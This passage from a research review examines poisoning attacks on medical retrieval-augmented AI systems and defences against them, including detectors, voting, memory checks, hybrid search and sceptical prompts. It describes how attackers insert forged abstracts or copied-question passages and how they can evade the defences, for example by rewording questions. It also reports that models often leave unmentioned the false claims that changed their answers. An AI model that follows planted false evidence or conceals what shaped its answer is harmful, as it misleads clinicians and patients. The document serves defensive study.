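| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 49.7% | 22.2% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
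| Mean of all 11 | 71.1% | 38.0% | 70.5% | 51.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the unaltered questions but lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers. MedGemma's medical training didn't make it more resistant. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but Gemini's results are a reason not to assume that greater knowledge will solve the problem.

The models' average accuracy was almost the same with a sentence supporting every answer option as with no sentences. This looks much better than GPT-4.1's results with one true and one false document. The models are newer, but the test design also helps them. The false sentences support different options and so contradict one another, whereas an attacker's passages would all support the same false answer.

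False sentences about the rules of treatment did the most damage. The models lost 64.1% of their correct answers when given invented exceptions to a rule and 60.9% when given false thresholds, but only 20.9% when given sentences that blamed an irrelevant detail of the case. A model may have learned a rule well without learning anything that excludes an obscure exception to it. A forged paper reporting that a standard drug is unsafe for one group of patients would exploit the same gap.

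The apparent source made an even larger difference. The models lost 18.5% of their correct answers when sentences were presented as a patient's belief, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 69.5% for sentences attributed to a guideline, protocol or hospital note. With medium reasoning, however, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more correct answers to plain statements than to those attributed to a medical authority. The models mostly discounted what patients said, but that wouldn't protect them against a forged abstract.

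Some of the changed answers may have been justified, since clinicians, clinical students and researchers who reviewed a sample of the questions judged that the original answer was still correct after the addition for 84.3% of them. They also reviewed 89 responses from three strong models and found that 38.2% gave a wrong answer, relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. The figure was 20.2% when two reviewers had to agree. About 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, a higher rate than for any strong commercial model in the main test, so the sample probably overrepresented failures.

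### Evidence, assertions and what the user sees

A false claim can change a model's answer without supporting evidence. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 questions from *MedMisBench* to compare fabricated medical claims with sentences that merely asserted which option was correct.

| Model | Chose the false option after a fabricated claim | Chose it after a bare assertion |
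|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |

Bi and colleagues' shopping agents showed the opposite pattern on average, recommending invented brands more often when the false pages offered apparent corroboration. The setting may explain the difference. A sentence that names the correct option in an exam question resembles an answer key, and the model may have learned to follow such hints, whereas the same sentence on a web page is just someone's opinion. The result for bare assertions therefore may not carry over to retrieved documents.

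A user often could not have told from the answer alone what had influenced it. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 did not mention the fabricated claim in 52% of its responses, or the bare assertion in 87%. Of the responses that left out the bare assertion, 61% chose the false option. The two open models mentioned the false sentence much more often in their reasoning traces, the working text they produce before answering, but commercial providers usually withhold these traces.

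### Whether reasoning and search help

More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the *MedMisBench* tests, GPT-5.4 lost 39.6% of its correct answers with no reasoning and 36.1% with medium reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similar amount between low and medium reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse with more reasoning, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's losses rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though its accuracy on the unaltered questions improved. Zhou and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that a model with more time to reason works out the consequences of the false sentence instead of questioning it.

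Live search looked more promising. On a small set of very hard questions, Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web, open pages and check whether their sources supported the answer. The false sentence made Gemini 3.1 Pro lose 81.5% of its correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. Flash-Lite lost 78.3% without search and 40.7% with it. The percentages imply that the set had 93 questions and that Gemini 3.1 Pro originally answered only about 30 correctly, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the unaltered questions by only 4 points, which suggests that it helped mainly by letting the model check the false sentence against other sources.

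*MedMisBench* and the study by Linzmayer and Elhadad both used multiple-choice questions with a sentence added at a fixed place, and neither tested a finished clinical assistant. A product may not search for confirmation unless prompted, and Bi and colleagues' agents rarely found any under their standard instructions. The search test was also easier than a real attack would be, because nobody had planted the false sentences on the web. The pages that the Gemini models found were therefore independent of the claim they were checking, whereas in a real attack the search results would also include the attacker's false pages.

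## Detecting poisoned passages

Language models often repeat the claims in false documents, so it is better to find those documents before they reach the model. A detector computes a score for each passage or answer and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of poisoned passages that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine passages that it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

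Most detectors measure traces that a particular kind of attack leaves in the text, in its embedding or in the model that processes it, rather than testing whether the passage is true.

### Fluency

The simplest trace is unpredictable wording. A language model goes through the passage w₁ to wₙ and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The passage's perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

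A perplexity filter removes the gibberish that Zhong and colleagues optimised. Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The operator needs only a language model and some genuine text for choosing a cutoff.

False passages in ordinary prose get past detectors. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) note in *TRIS* that attack text written by a language model is often more fluent than genuine web text. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that 78.2% of the forged abstracts from Scorpius, their attack on a medical knowledge graph, passed a check based on GPT-4.

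An operator could reverse the filter and flag text that is too predictable. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023), ChatGPT's abstracts had lower perplexity than the originals, but a detection tool identified only a third of the generated abstracts. A strict minimum for perplexity would also remove genuine abstracts that scientists had drafted with a language model, and it would miss forgeries written by hand.

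### Embedding length

Passages optimised against Contriever have embeddings about five times as long as ordinary ones, so an operator can also flag embeddings of unusual length. This requires a sample of genuine embeddings but no examples of attacks.

Xian and colleagues tried this check on the passages with copied questions from their medical tests. It caught more than 95% of these passages with Contriever but fewer than half with MedCPT and SPECTER. Xian and colleagues don't report its false-alarm rate.

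The check probably worked well because of differences in text length. Contriever's embeddings have larger norms for longer texts, and many of the poisoned passages were short. A BioASQ question averages 17 tokens and the invented student's details add a few dozen, while the PubMed abstracts average 296. For those questions, a word count might have worked just as well. A forged abstract of normal length would pass the check, and the check can't work if a system scales all its embeddings to the same norm.

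### Distance from trusted documents

Xian and colleagues' own detector measures how far a passage's embedding lies from those of trusted documents. They designed it for a provider who has full access to the retriever, collects documents from public websites and wants to screen them before adding them to the corpus. The provider chooses a set of questions to protect and gathers clean documents that belong with them, which form the anchor set. Let μ be the mean of the anchor embeddings and S their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. A new document with embedding X gets the score

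s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (X − μ)

where Σ_β is an adjusted version of S. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance. It works like an ordinary squared distance, except that a direction counts for more if the anchor documents vary little along it.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the trusted anchor documents were centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 9 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. Documents at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre, but the first scores 3²/9 = 1, which is typical, while the second scores 3²/0.25 = 36, because hardly any anchor document lies that far from the centre vertically.

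Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a modest anchor set may show almost no variation along some of them. Dividing by a variance close to zero would give huge, unreliable scores. Xian and colleagues therefore pull all the variances towards their average, a technique called shrinkage:

Σ_β = (1 − β)S + β (Tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shrinkage. In the example, the average variance is 4.625. With β = 0.1, the variances become 8.56 and 0.69, and the two documents score 1.05 and 13.1 instead of 1 and 36. Full shrinkage would weight every direction equally, which is equivalent to using ordinary distance, and ordinary distance did not separate poisoned passages from clean ones. Xian and colleagues choose β by cross-validation. In their tests, raising β from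 0.001 to 0.2 lowered the detection rate only slightly, from 99% to between 95% and 98%.

The provider flags any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchor documents' scores. In the medical tests with MedCPT and SPECTER, this caught more than 98% of the poisoned passages. It also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

The method works well on poisoned passages that contain the question, because they are much closer to it than genuine documents are. With Contriever, a copy of an MMLU question scores about 17 standard deviations above the average genuine match. The detector doesn't measure this gap directly, because the anchor set mixes documents for many questions. But a passage dominated by a question probably lies in a direction where trusted documents are rare.

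Xian and colleagues explain the result by saying that poisoned passages tend to be perpendicular to clean documents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also did well with MedCPT, whose genuine matches are far from perpendicular to the question. The detector may partly be responding to something simpler, such as the style of an exam question, which is unusual in a textbook or an abstract.

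A well-written forged paper would probably not stand out. An abstract claiming that antibiotics shorten colds has the same vocabulary, format and length as genuine abstracts on the subject, and reversing a finding barely changes its embedding. The embedding should therefore be close to those of the anchor documents, and the detector would flag the forgery about as often as a genuine abstract. Xian and colleagues did not test passages of this kind. A paper on an invented disease might stand out because no trusted document covers the subject, but the first genuine report of a new disease would stand out for the same reason.

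The false-alarm rate on new documents is also uncertain. The threshold is set so that 5% of the anchor documents cross it, but Xian and colleagues report neither the size of the anchor set nor the false-alarm rate on genuine documents outside it. New documents tend to score higher than the anchors because μ and S were fitted to the anchors. With normally distributed 768-dimensional embeddings, 2,000 anchor documents and no shrinkage, new genuine documents would score about 63% higher on average, and almost all of them would cross the threshold. Shrinkage or a larger anchor set reduces this difference. With 50,000 anchor documents, it would be less than 2%.

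### The model's internal activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes the input, rather than in the passages. It records the activations at the last input token, just before the answer begins, on the theory that they differ when the model is about to repeat a poisoned claim.

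The detector learns the difference from examples, so the operator must first poison a copy of the system and collect both correct and poisoned answers. A small neural network then trains on sets of three: an example x_a, another of the same kind x_p, and one of the other kind x_n. Training reduces

L = max( Dist(x_a, x_p) − Dist(x_a, x_n) + margin, 0 )

The loss is zero when x_n is farther from x_a than x_p is, by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and gives the answer that example's label.

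Across five models and three collections, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of the answers that PoisonedRAG had changed. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.1% to 7.0% and averaged 2%, slightly above the "close to 1%" stated in the paper's abstract. The results were similar with a single injected passage, with open-ended questions, and with passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method or by an attack based on small typing errors.

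An ordinary text classifier given only the retrieved passages did nearly as well as the activation-based detector. It caught 94.6% to 97.7% of the attacks, with false alarm rates of 1.8% to 7.0%. The poisoned passages evidently had a recognisable style, perhaps because they included the copied question, so the activations may reflect that style as much as the falsehood.

The training examples were also unusually clear-cut, pairing correct answers with accurate passages and false answers with poisoned ones. A medical system will also retrieve genuine trials that overturn old advice. If the activations mainly reflect a conflict with the model's training, RevPRAG would flag those trials too. It could also miss a forged paper on a new disease, because the paper would not contradict anything the model had learned. Tan and colleagues tested neither case, and their models were small, with at most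 13 billion parameters.

RevPRAG takes only about two milliseconds per answer, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have. It also flags only the answer, so the operator still has to work out which passage was responsible.

### Three checks in a row

Bin Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, filters the retrieved passages before the model receives them. It retrieves 50 passages, embeds them again with a second model, sorts the new embeddings into three clusters and keeps only the largest. It then discards any remaining passage whose first 20 tokens overlap too much with the question.

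In the last check, a language model answers the question without any passages, then judges each passage separately on whether its claim fits that answer. TRIS drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts the model's answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update. The operator can leave this check off, run it always, or run it only when the other two disagree.

With clustering and the overlap check, TRIS cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The answering model was GPT-3.5. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions under different combinations of checks.

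| Checks in use | Attack with a copied question | Attack with optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap with the question | 4% | about 71% |
| Language model | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and language model | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Almost all the protection in the first column comes from checking for a copied question, and an attacker can avoid that check by rewording the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the questions, an average of 4.97 of the five poisoned passages still reached the top 50 on Natural Questions, and the overlap check removed only about one passage per hundred questions. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 45% without a defence. Turning on the language model's check lowered the success rate to 15% and raised the share of correct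 answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for individual passages, but its figures allow an estimate. In the test with reworded questions, clustering removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question and left 2.51 of the five poisoned ones. It removed about half of the poisoned passages and almost a third of the genuine ones. Many of those genuine passages were probably irrelevant, so removing them may not have harmed the answers much. The loss could matter more for a medical question on which only two or three abstracts have evidence.

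Clustering also depends on retrieving enough passages. When only five were retrieved, as in many RAG systems, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues had expected the second embedding model to help because an attacker tunes passages to the retriever. But using the retriever's own embeddings instead did not significantly change the results, which they report as evidence against this reasoning.

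A forged abstract about antibiotics and colds would probably pass the first two checks, because it belongs in the same cluster as the genuine trials and doesn't open with a patient's question. The language model check should catch it, because current models correctly answer whether antibiotics treat colds. For a new drug, the model has no answer to compare with the abstract. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, and the check abstained on all of them. It therefore wrongly dropped none of the 50 genuine documents, but it could not have caught a false one. The other two checks removed all 30 poisoned passages in that test, but a forged abstract would lack the features they detected.

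The exception for legitimate updates is another weakness, although without it the check would delete every paper that changes medical practice. ToxicRAG and CorruptRAG present their false answers as updates, and a forged trial would naturally do the same. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test such passages. Even without them, the language model's check sometimes did harm by removing genuine evidence. On HotpotQA, adding it to the other two checks raised the success of the copied-question attack from 12% to 31%.

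### False alarms in a database of millions

A detector that works well on a balanced test set can be useless on a large collection in which almost everything is genuine. Let π be the share of documents that are forged, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are correct is then

πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

Suppose PubMed contained five forged papers aimed at one question and a detector caught all five. With PubMed's 23.9 million abstracts rounded down to 23 million, the formula gives the following results.

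| False-alarm rate | Genuine abstracts flagged | Share of alerts that are forged papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,150,000 | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 230,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 23,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.0004% | 92 | 5% |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate implied by Xian and colleagues' threshold. A reviewer spending one minute on each alert would need more than 19,000 hours to check them all. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 4.6 million genuine abstracts.

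The first row also applies a threshold derived from a small anchor set to all of PubMed, which the method was not designed for. The anchor documents concern the questions that the provider wants to protect, but most PubMed abstracts are about other topics. These abstracts could lie far from the anchors, so the real number of false alarms could be much higher than 1.15 million.

Deleting everything the detector flags, without review, would remove one genuine abstract in 20 from the search. Running the detector only on retrieved passages avoids scanning the whole database, but if each of five genuine passages has an independent 5% chance of removal, 23% of questions would lose at least one. Such a loss matters little on a subject with hundreds of papers but a lot for a disease with a single trial.

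Topaz and colleagues faced the same problem in their audit of fabricated references. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the greatest technical difficulty, because the team had to check more than 97 million references. A 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged nearly five million references, while the audit reported 4,046 as fabricated. If 91% of those really were fabricated, as the team's manual check suggests, the false-alarm rate was only about four per million, or 0.0004%. The rate could be that low because looking up a reference is much easier than checking a trial's findings. Even if a detector of poisoned passages matched that rate, 92 of the 97 alerts in the last row of the table would be false.

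### Whether doctors recognise fabricated abstracts

Someone has to review the alerts, and doctors also read abstracts that no detector has flagged. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a small trial published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half made accurate claims, and the rest made false claims with plausible explanations.

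The doctors said they would act on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). The odds of acting were about 2.5 times as high for the accurate abstracts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 6.73, so chance could explain the difference. The interval also matches one calculated as if all 80 ratings were independent, although each doctor gave four. The doctors' ratings of accuracy, precision, structure and grammar did not differ significantly between accurate and false abstracts.

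The trial measured whether doctors would act on an abstract, and a careful doctor might believe a true finding but decline to act on it because one abstract is weak evidence. The result is still discouraging, since these were specialists reading about medicine without the time pressure of a real patient.

Other studies tested whether readers can tell that a machine wrote an abstract. In the 2023 comparison, eight experts judged 84% to 100% of abstracts correctly, depending on the format. In 2024, *Human-Written vs AI-Generated Texts in Orthopedic Academic Literature* found that neither the researchers nor the detection software could identify the machine-written texts.

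Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, ran a more careful test with newer models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts, including the originals, and correctly identified 49.3% of the machine-written ones (40.0% of Claude's) and 62.4% of the human-written ones. Urologists who felt confident were no more likely to be right, and they agreed with each other about as often as if they had guessed at random.

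All of those abstracts described real studies, so the experiment shows only that style is a poor guide to authorship. Authorship is also the wrong thing to check, because an honest scientist may use a language model and a forger may write without one. Even careful experts can miss fabrications. Topaz, who studies AI in medicine, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references because such tools invent them, but he missed a fabricated one that the journal's editor noticed.

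Human review would therefore add little to a detector that raises too many alerts. If refusing to act on an abstract counts as rejecting it, doctors who performed like those in the German trial would reject about 259,000 of the 1.15 million genuine abstracts in the example and accept about three of the five forged ones.

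## Limiting the harm from passages that go undetected

Some forged papers will get past every detector and reviewer. Several defences are therefore designed to stop false passages that reach the top-k from determining the answer. Others record where each passage came from, so that the operator can give doubtful sources less weight and remove false passages later.

### Answering from each passage separately

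A language model normally processes all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive passage can change how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question once from each passage, without access to the others, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The system then combines the answers.

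For multiple-choice questions, the defense takes a vote among the answers produced from each passage. If three of ten passages are poisoned and the other seven all yield the right answer, that answer wins by seven votes to three. If the attacker fills all five places in a top five, as PoisonedRAG often did, every vote comes from a poisoned passage.

If k′ of the k retrieved passages are poisoned, they have pushed out the k′ lowest-ranked honest ones, and k − k′ honest passages remain. Each poisoned passage adds at most one vote, so voting is guaranteed to return the leading answer among the remaining honest passages if that answer is ahead by more than k′ votes, whatever the poisoned passages contain.

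Voting works less well in real searches, because many honest passages don't contain the answer. Suppose three of ten passages are poisoned and only three of the other seven give the right answer. The vote is then tied, even though seven of the ten passages are honest.

A simple vote also fails for free-form answers, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG instead counts the keywords in the separate answers, drops the rare ones and has the model answer again using only the remaining keywords. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word across the passages.

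The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages from Google Search. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly if one of the ten passages is poisoned. The other columns are for searches without an attack.

| Task | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with RobustRAG | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
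| News questions, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

In a test with an actual PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions, RobustRAG lowered the attack's success rate from 38% to 9%. It reduced accuracy slightly on short answers and more on longer ones. The quality score for biographies fell from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100 with the keyword method, but only to 70.6 with one version of the next-word method. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

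The guarantee can be computed only for test questions, because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be poisoned. An operator therefore can't tell whether a patient's question is covered. The guarantee also shrinks as the number of poisoned passages grows, and reaches zero when five of the ten are poisoned.

The keyword version is easier to influence than a majority vote. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword stays if it appears in three answers or in a fifth of them, whichever is fewer. If all ten passages yield an answer, two poisoned ones can add the false answer to the list alongside the true one. If only five yield an answer, one poisoned passage is enough, and the model has to choose between the keywords.

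### Checking passages against the model's memory

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that can still work when most of the retrieved passages are false. It first sorts the passages into two clusters by their embeddings. False passages written for the same question and answer tend to form a tight cluster, which TrustRAG removes if its members also share much of their wording. A single false passage forms no such cluster, so this step leaves it in place.

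The model then writes an account of the topic from memory. It compares this text with the remaining passages, groups those that agree and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant. Finally, it answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable, its memory or the passages.

The table shows how GPT-4o did on Natural Questions with one false passage per question. Astute RAG is an earlier system that also compares passages with the model's memory but has no clustering step.

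| System | Gave the target answer | Correct under attack | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 39% | 56% | 76% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 39% | 45% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 35% | 57% | 76% |
| Astute RAG | 6% | 82% | 81% |
| TrustRAG, both steps | 4% | 83% | 84% |

Nearly all of TrustRAG's protection here came from the model's memory. Clustering matters more when there are several false passages. With Llama 3.1 8B and a poisoning rate of 100%, clustering alone lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 98% to 6%. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. When there was no attack, it never lowered accuracy across three models and three collections. RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 31 points in the same comparison, far more than Xiang and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and passages, and perhaps somewhat different implementations.

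One of TrustRAG's results is hard to explain. Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval, but 67% with TrustRAG at a poisoning rate of 100%. Discarding false passages cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, so either some genuine passages were still in the context, or TrustRAG's prompts helped the model recall more than a plain question did.

Bin Munir and colleagues compared both systems with their own defence, TRIS. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG held the answer success rate to 1% but answered only 5% of questions correctly. HotpotQA questions need two passages, so isolating passages does lower accuracy, but probably not by that much. In a smaller test of 30 questions, RobustRAG answered 53% correctly with the same setting and 67% with a better threshold. RobustRAG also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

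TrustRAG let through 20% of attacks on MS MARCO, compared with 4% for TRIS. However, Bin Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG as ranking passages by a learned trust score, while the published system uses clustering and needs no training, so they may have tested a different system.

Any defence that deletes passages will sometimes delete genuine ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) reduces this risk by removing a passage only if clustering and a separate check of its meaning both flag it. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of genuine passages and catches 80% of false ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both lowers wrongful deletions to 1% but also lowers detection to 64%.

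### Changing what gets retrieved

Retrieving more passages is the simplest change an operator can make, but it helps little unless the extra passages answer the question. The attacker can also respond by adding more false passages. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded more often when the attacker added more than five passages per question.

Extra passages help more with voting, where each one that contains the answer adds a vote. RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy rose as the number of passages increased from 2 to 20, but the gains were smaller after 10 because lower-ranked passages are less relevant.

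Hybrid search combines dense retrieval with BM25. In Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, the formula is

score(q,d) = α·v(q,d) + (1 − α)·b(q,d)

where v is the dense score and b the BM25 score for question q and document d, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. With α at 0.5, a passage optimised only against the dense retriever might score 1 on v and 0 on b, for a total of 0.5. An honest passage with 0.8 and 0.7 would beat it with 0.75. But a forged abstract that names the right drug and disease could score 0.9 on both.

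Thornton tested the idea on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack used a pair of optimised documents and counted as a retrieval success only if both reached the top five. Dense search retrieved 19 of 50 pairs (38%), and hybrid search retrieved none. When the optimisation targeted both scores, hybrid search retrieved 20% to 44% of the pairs, but that test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the pairs had less competition.

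On Wikipedia articles, hybrid search retrieved all 25 pairs at every setting, as dense search did. This contradicts Thornton's conclusion that hybrid search can eliminate attacks aimed only at the dense score. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also turned up for harmless questions and so were not stealthy. That might help an operator notice them, but it doesn't protect the person who receives the answer.

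Copying the question also gets around the defence, because the copy matches the question in both words and meaning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that copied questions accounted for most of the damage to BM25's rankings, and that text added after them could also shift hybrid rankings. With a small dense retriever, poisoned passages reached the results for every target question in both datasets. Hybrid search is still a sensible default. Many systems already use it to improve ordinary results, so they get its protection against gibberish with almost no extra work.

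The choice of retriever also affects how often false passages rank first. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su and colleagues added five false passages for each question from Natural Questions. At least one ranked first for 88% of questions with Contriever trained on MS MARCO, but for only 54% with Karpukhin and colleagues' DPR. True passages written in the same way ranked first for 75% of questions with DPR. DPR may rank true passages first more often because it was trained on Natural Questions, in which case this advantage wouldn't carry over to a question about a new drug.

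Ordinary rerankers are an unreliable safeguard, since they have placed false health pages above most of the helpful ones. *ProGRank* (2026) proposes a reranking step designed to counter poisoning, which adjusts the scores using signals from the retriever and leaves the text unchanged. But a forged abstract that ranks highly because of its subject would probably produce normal signals.

### Asking the model to be sceptical

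The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the prompt. Su and colleagues gave models a question with two possible answers and one passage, and compared three prompts. The sceptical prompt told the model to use its own judgment if the passage seemed incorrect or misleading, another was neutral, and the third told the model to trust the passage over its own judgment.

The table shows scores on Natural Questions. They are F1 scores that count "I don't know" as less costly than a wrong answer.

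| Model | No passage | False passage, neutral | False passage, sceptical | False passage, trusting | True passage, neutral | True passage, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 32.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 37.4 | 44.0 | 29.8 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.4 | 35.5 | 79.0 | 5.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 59.8 | 86.0 | 25.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 18.5 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

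The sceptical prompt helped the stronger models a great deal when the passage was false, and lowered their scores by at most two points when it was true. It made GPT-3.5 worse. Even with the sceptical prompt, even the best models did worse with a false passage than with no passage.

The test was easier than real use because the model only had to recognise the correct answer, which was always one of the options. The sceptical prompt also made models less likely to express uncertainty. GPT-4 chose "I don't know" for 14% of questions with the neutral prompt and for none with the sceptical one. A patient might be better off if the model said it didn't know.

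The trusting prompt resembles a common instruction in medical systems, to answer only from the supplied papers. That instruction makes sense when the main worry is that the model will invent something, but it removes the model's best defence if one of the papers is forged.

### Rare diseases and new drugs

All of these defences rely on genuine evidence, either in the retrieved passages or in what the model learned during training. Both sources contain plenty of it for the question about antibiotics and colds. A new drug might have only one published trial, and the model may have finished training before that trial came out.

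If an attacker adds two forged trials of that drug, voting favours the false answer by two to one. Retrieving more passages brings in papers on other drugs, which don't answer the question. Hybrid search doesn't help either, because all three abstracts name the drug. A sceptical model has no basis for preferring the genuine trial. If the model guesses the answer from what it learned about similar drugs, a memory check might even discard the genuine trial because its result differs from that guess.

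Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones. They don't try to provide a guarantee for such questions with their system.

An operator could require the system to find several independent papers before giving a definite answer, and otherwise to report that the evidence is thin. If the minimum were three, the system would give no definite answer about this drug before the attack. After the attack it would have three papers, two of them forged, so the rule would work only if the operator could tell that the forged papers were not independent. The rule would also prevent definite answers about many rare diseases, where a doctor may have the most to gain from a search.

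### Weighting sources

A system could also give some sources more weight than others. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this using the order of the search results. As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each passage separately. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest set of passages with no contradictions and gives only that set to the language model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked passages.

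Suppose the search for antibiotics and colds returns five abstracts, and those ranked first and fourth are forged. The other three agree with each other, so they form the largest set and the system drops the forgeries. But if only four abstracts come back, two genuine and two forged, the two sets are the same size. The system then keeps the set containing the top-ranked abstract, which is forged.

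Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no malicious passages if at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted, the number of passages is large and the contradiction model makes few mistakes. The last condition is demanding, since the model must wrongly mark fewer than 6.25% of honest pairs as contradictory when there are eight honest passages, and fewer than about 3% when there are 16. The model they use makes errors on about 9% of ordinary test items, although this includes other kinds of mistakes. If it made no mistakes, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the passages were corrupted.

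Using rank as a sign of reliability is reasonable for web search, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. It makes much less sense for a plain dense index, which ranks passages by their similarity to the question. Xiang and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *ReliabilityRAG*, had declined to use rank a year earlier because attackers can manipulate it.

The same method can use explicit weights, such as citation counts or a learned reliability score. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a related system that spreads trust between connected documents. In medicine, an operator might count a journal trial as three votes and a preprint as one, so one genuine trial would outvote two forged preprints three to two. But a forged trial in a careless journal would still get three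 votes, and a genuine preprint about a new danger would get only one.

### Curated collections and retractions

A hospital could index only approved journals and guidelines. This rule would have kept out both preprints about the invented disease bixonimania, but it might have let in the peer-reviewed Cureus paper that cited one of them.

Checking for retractions takes less work and loses almost nothing of value. The operator regularly compares the identifiers of indexed papers with retraction notices, then removes or labels every passage from a retracted paper. Even a daily check would have missed the Cureus paper until the journal retracted it. The check also misses papers written in good faith that repeat a retracted claim, unless the operator looks for papers that cite the retracted one.

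### New findings that contradict the consensus

These protections can also suppress true results, because a system that stops a single false passage from changing an answer will also stop a single true one. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked a bacterium to stomach ulcers, which most doctors then blamed on stress and excess acid. A system that took a vote among the papers of the time would have rejected their finding, and one that checked new papers against older knowledge would probably have done the same.

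Source weighting has a similar drawback when it favours older, more heavily cited papers, and a strictly curated index may omit a new finding altogether. An operator could adjust the rules to the harm an error could do. A warning that a drug harms patients might deserve a mention on weaker evidence than a claim that it works, because wrongly ignoring the warning does more harm, although a competitor of the drug's maker could forge such a warning too.

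When papers disagree, it would often be better to show a doctor the disagreement. The answer could give the view that most papers support, then describe the conflicting paper with its date, source and study size. That would keep a genuine discovery visible without presenting a forgery as settled fact. The tests of RobustRAG and TrustRAG mostly score short answers as right or wrong, so they don't measure how well a system presents disagreement.

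### Tracing a wrong answer

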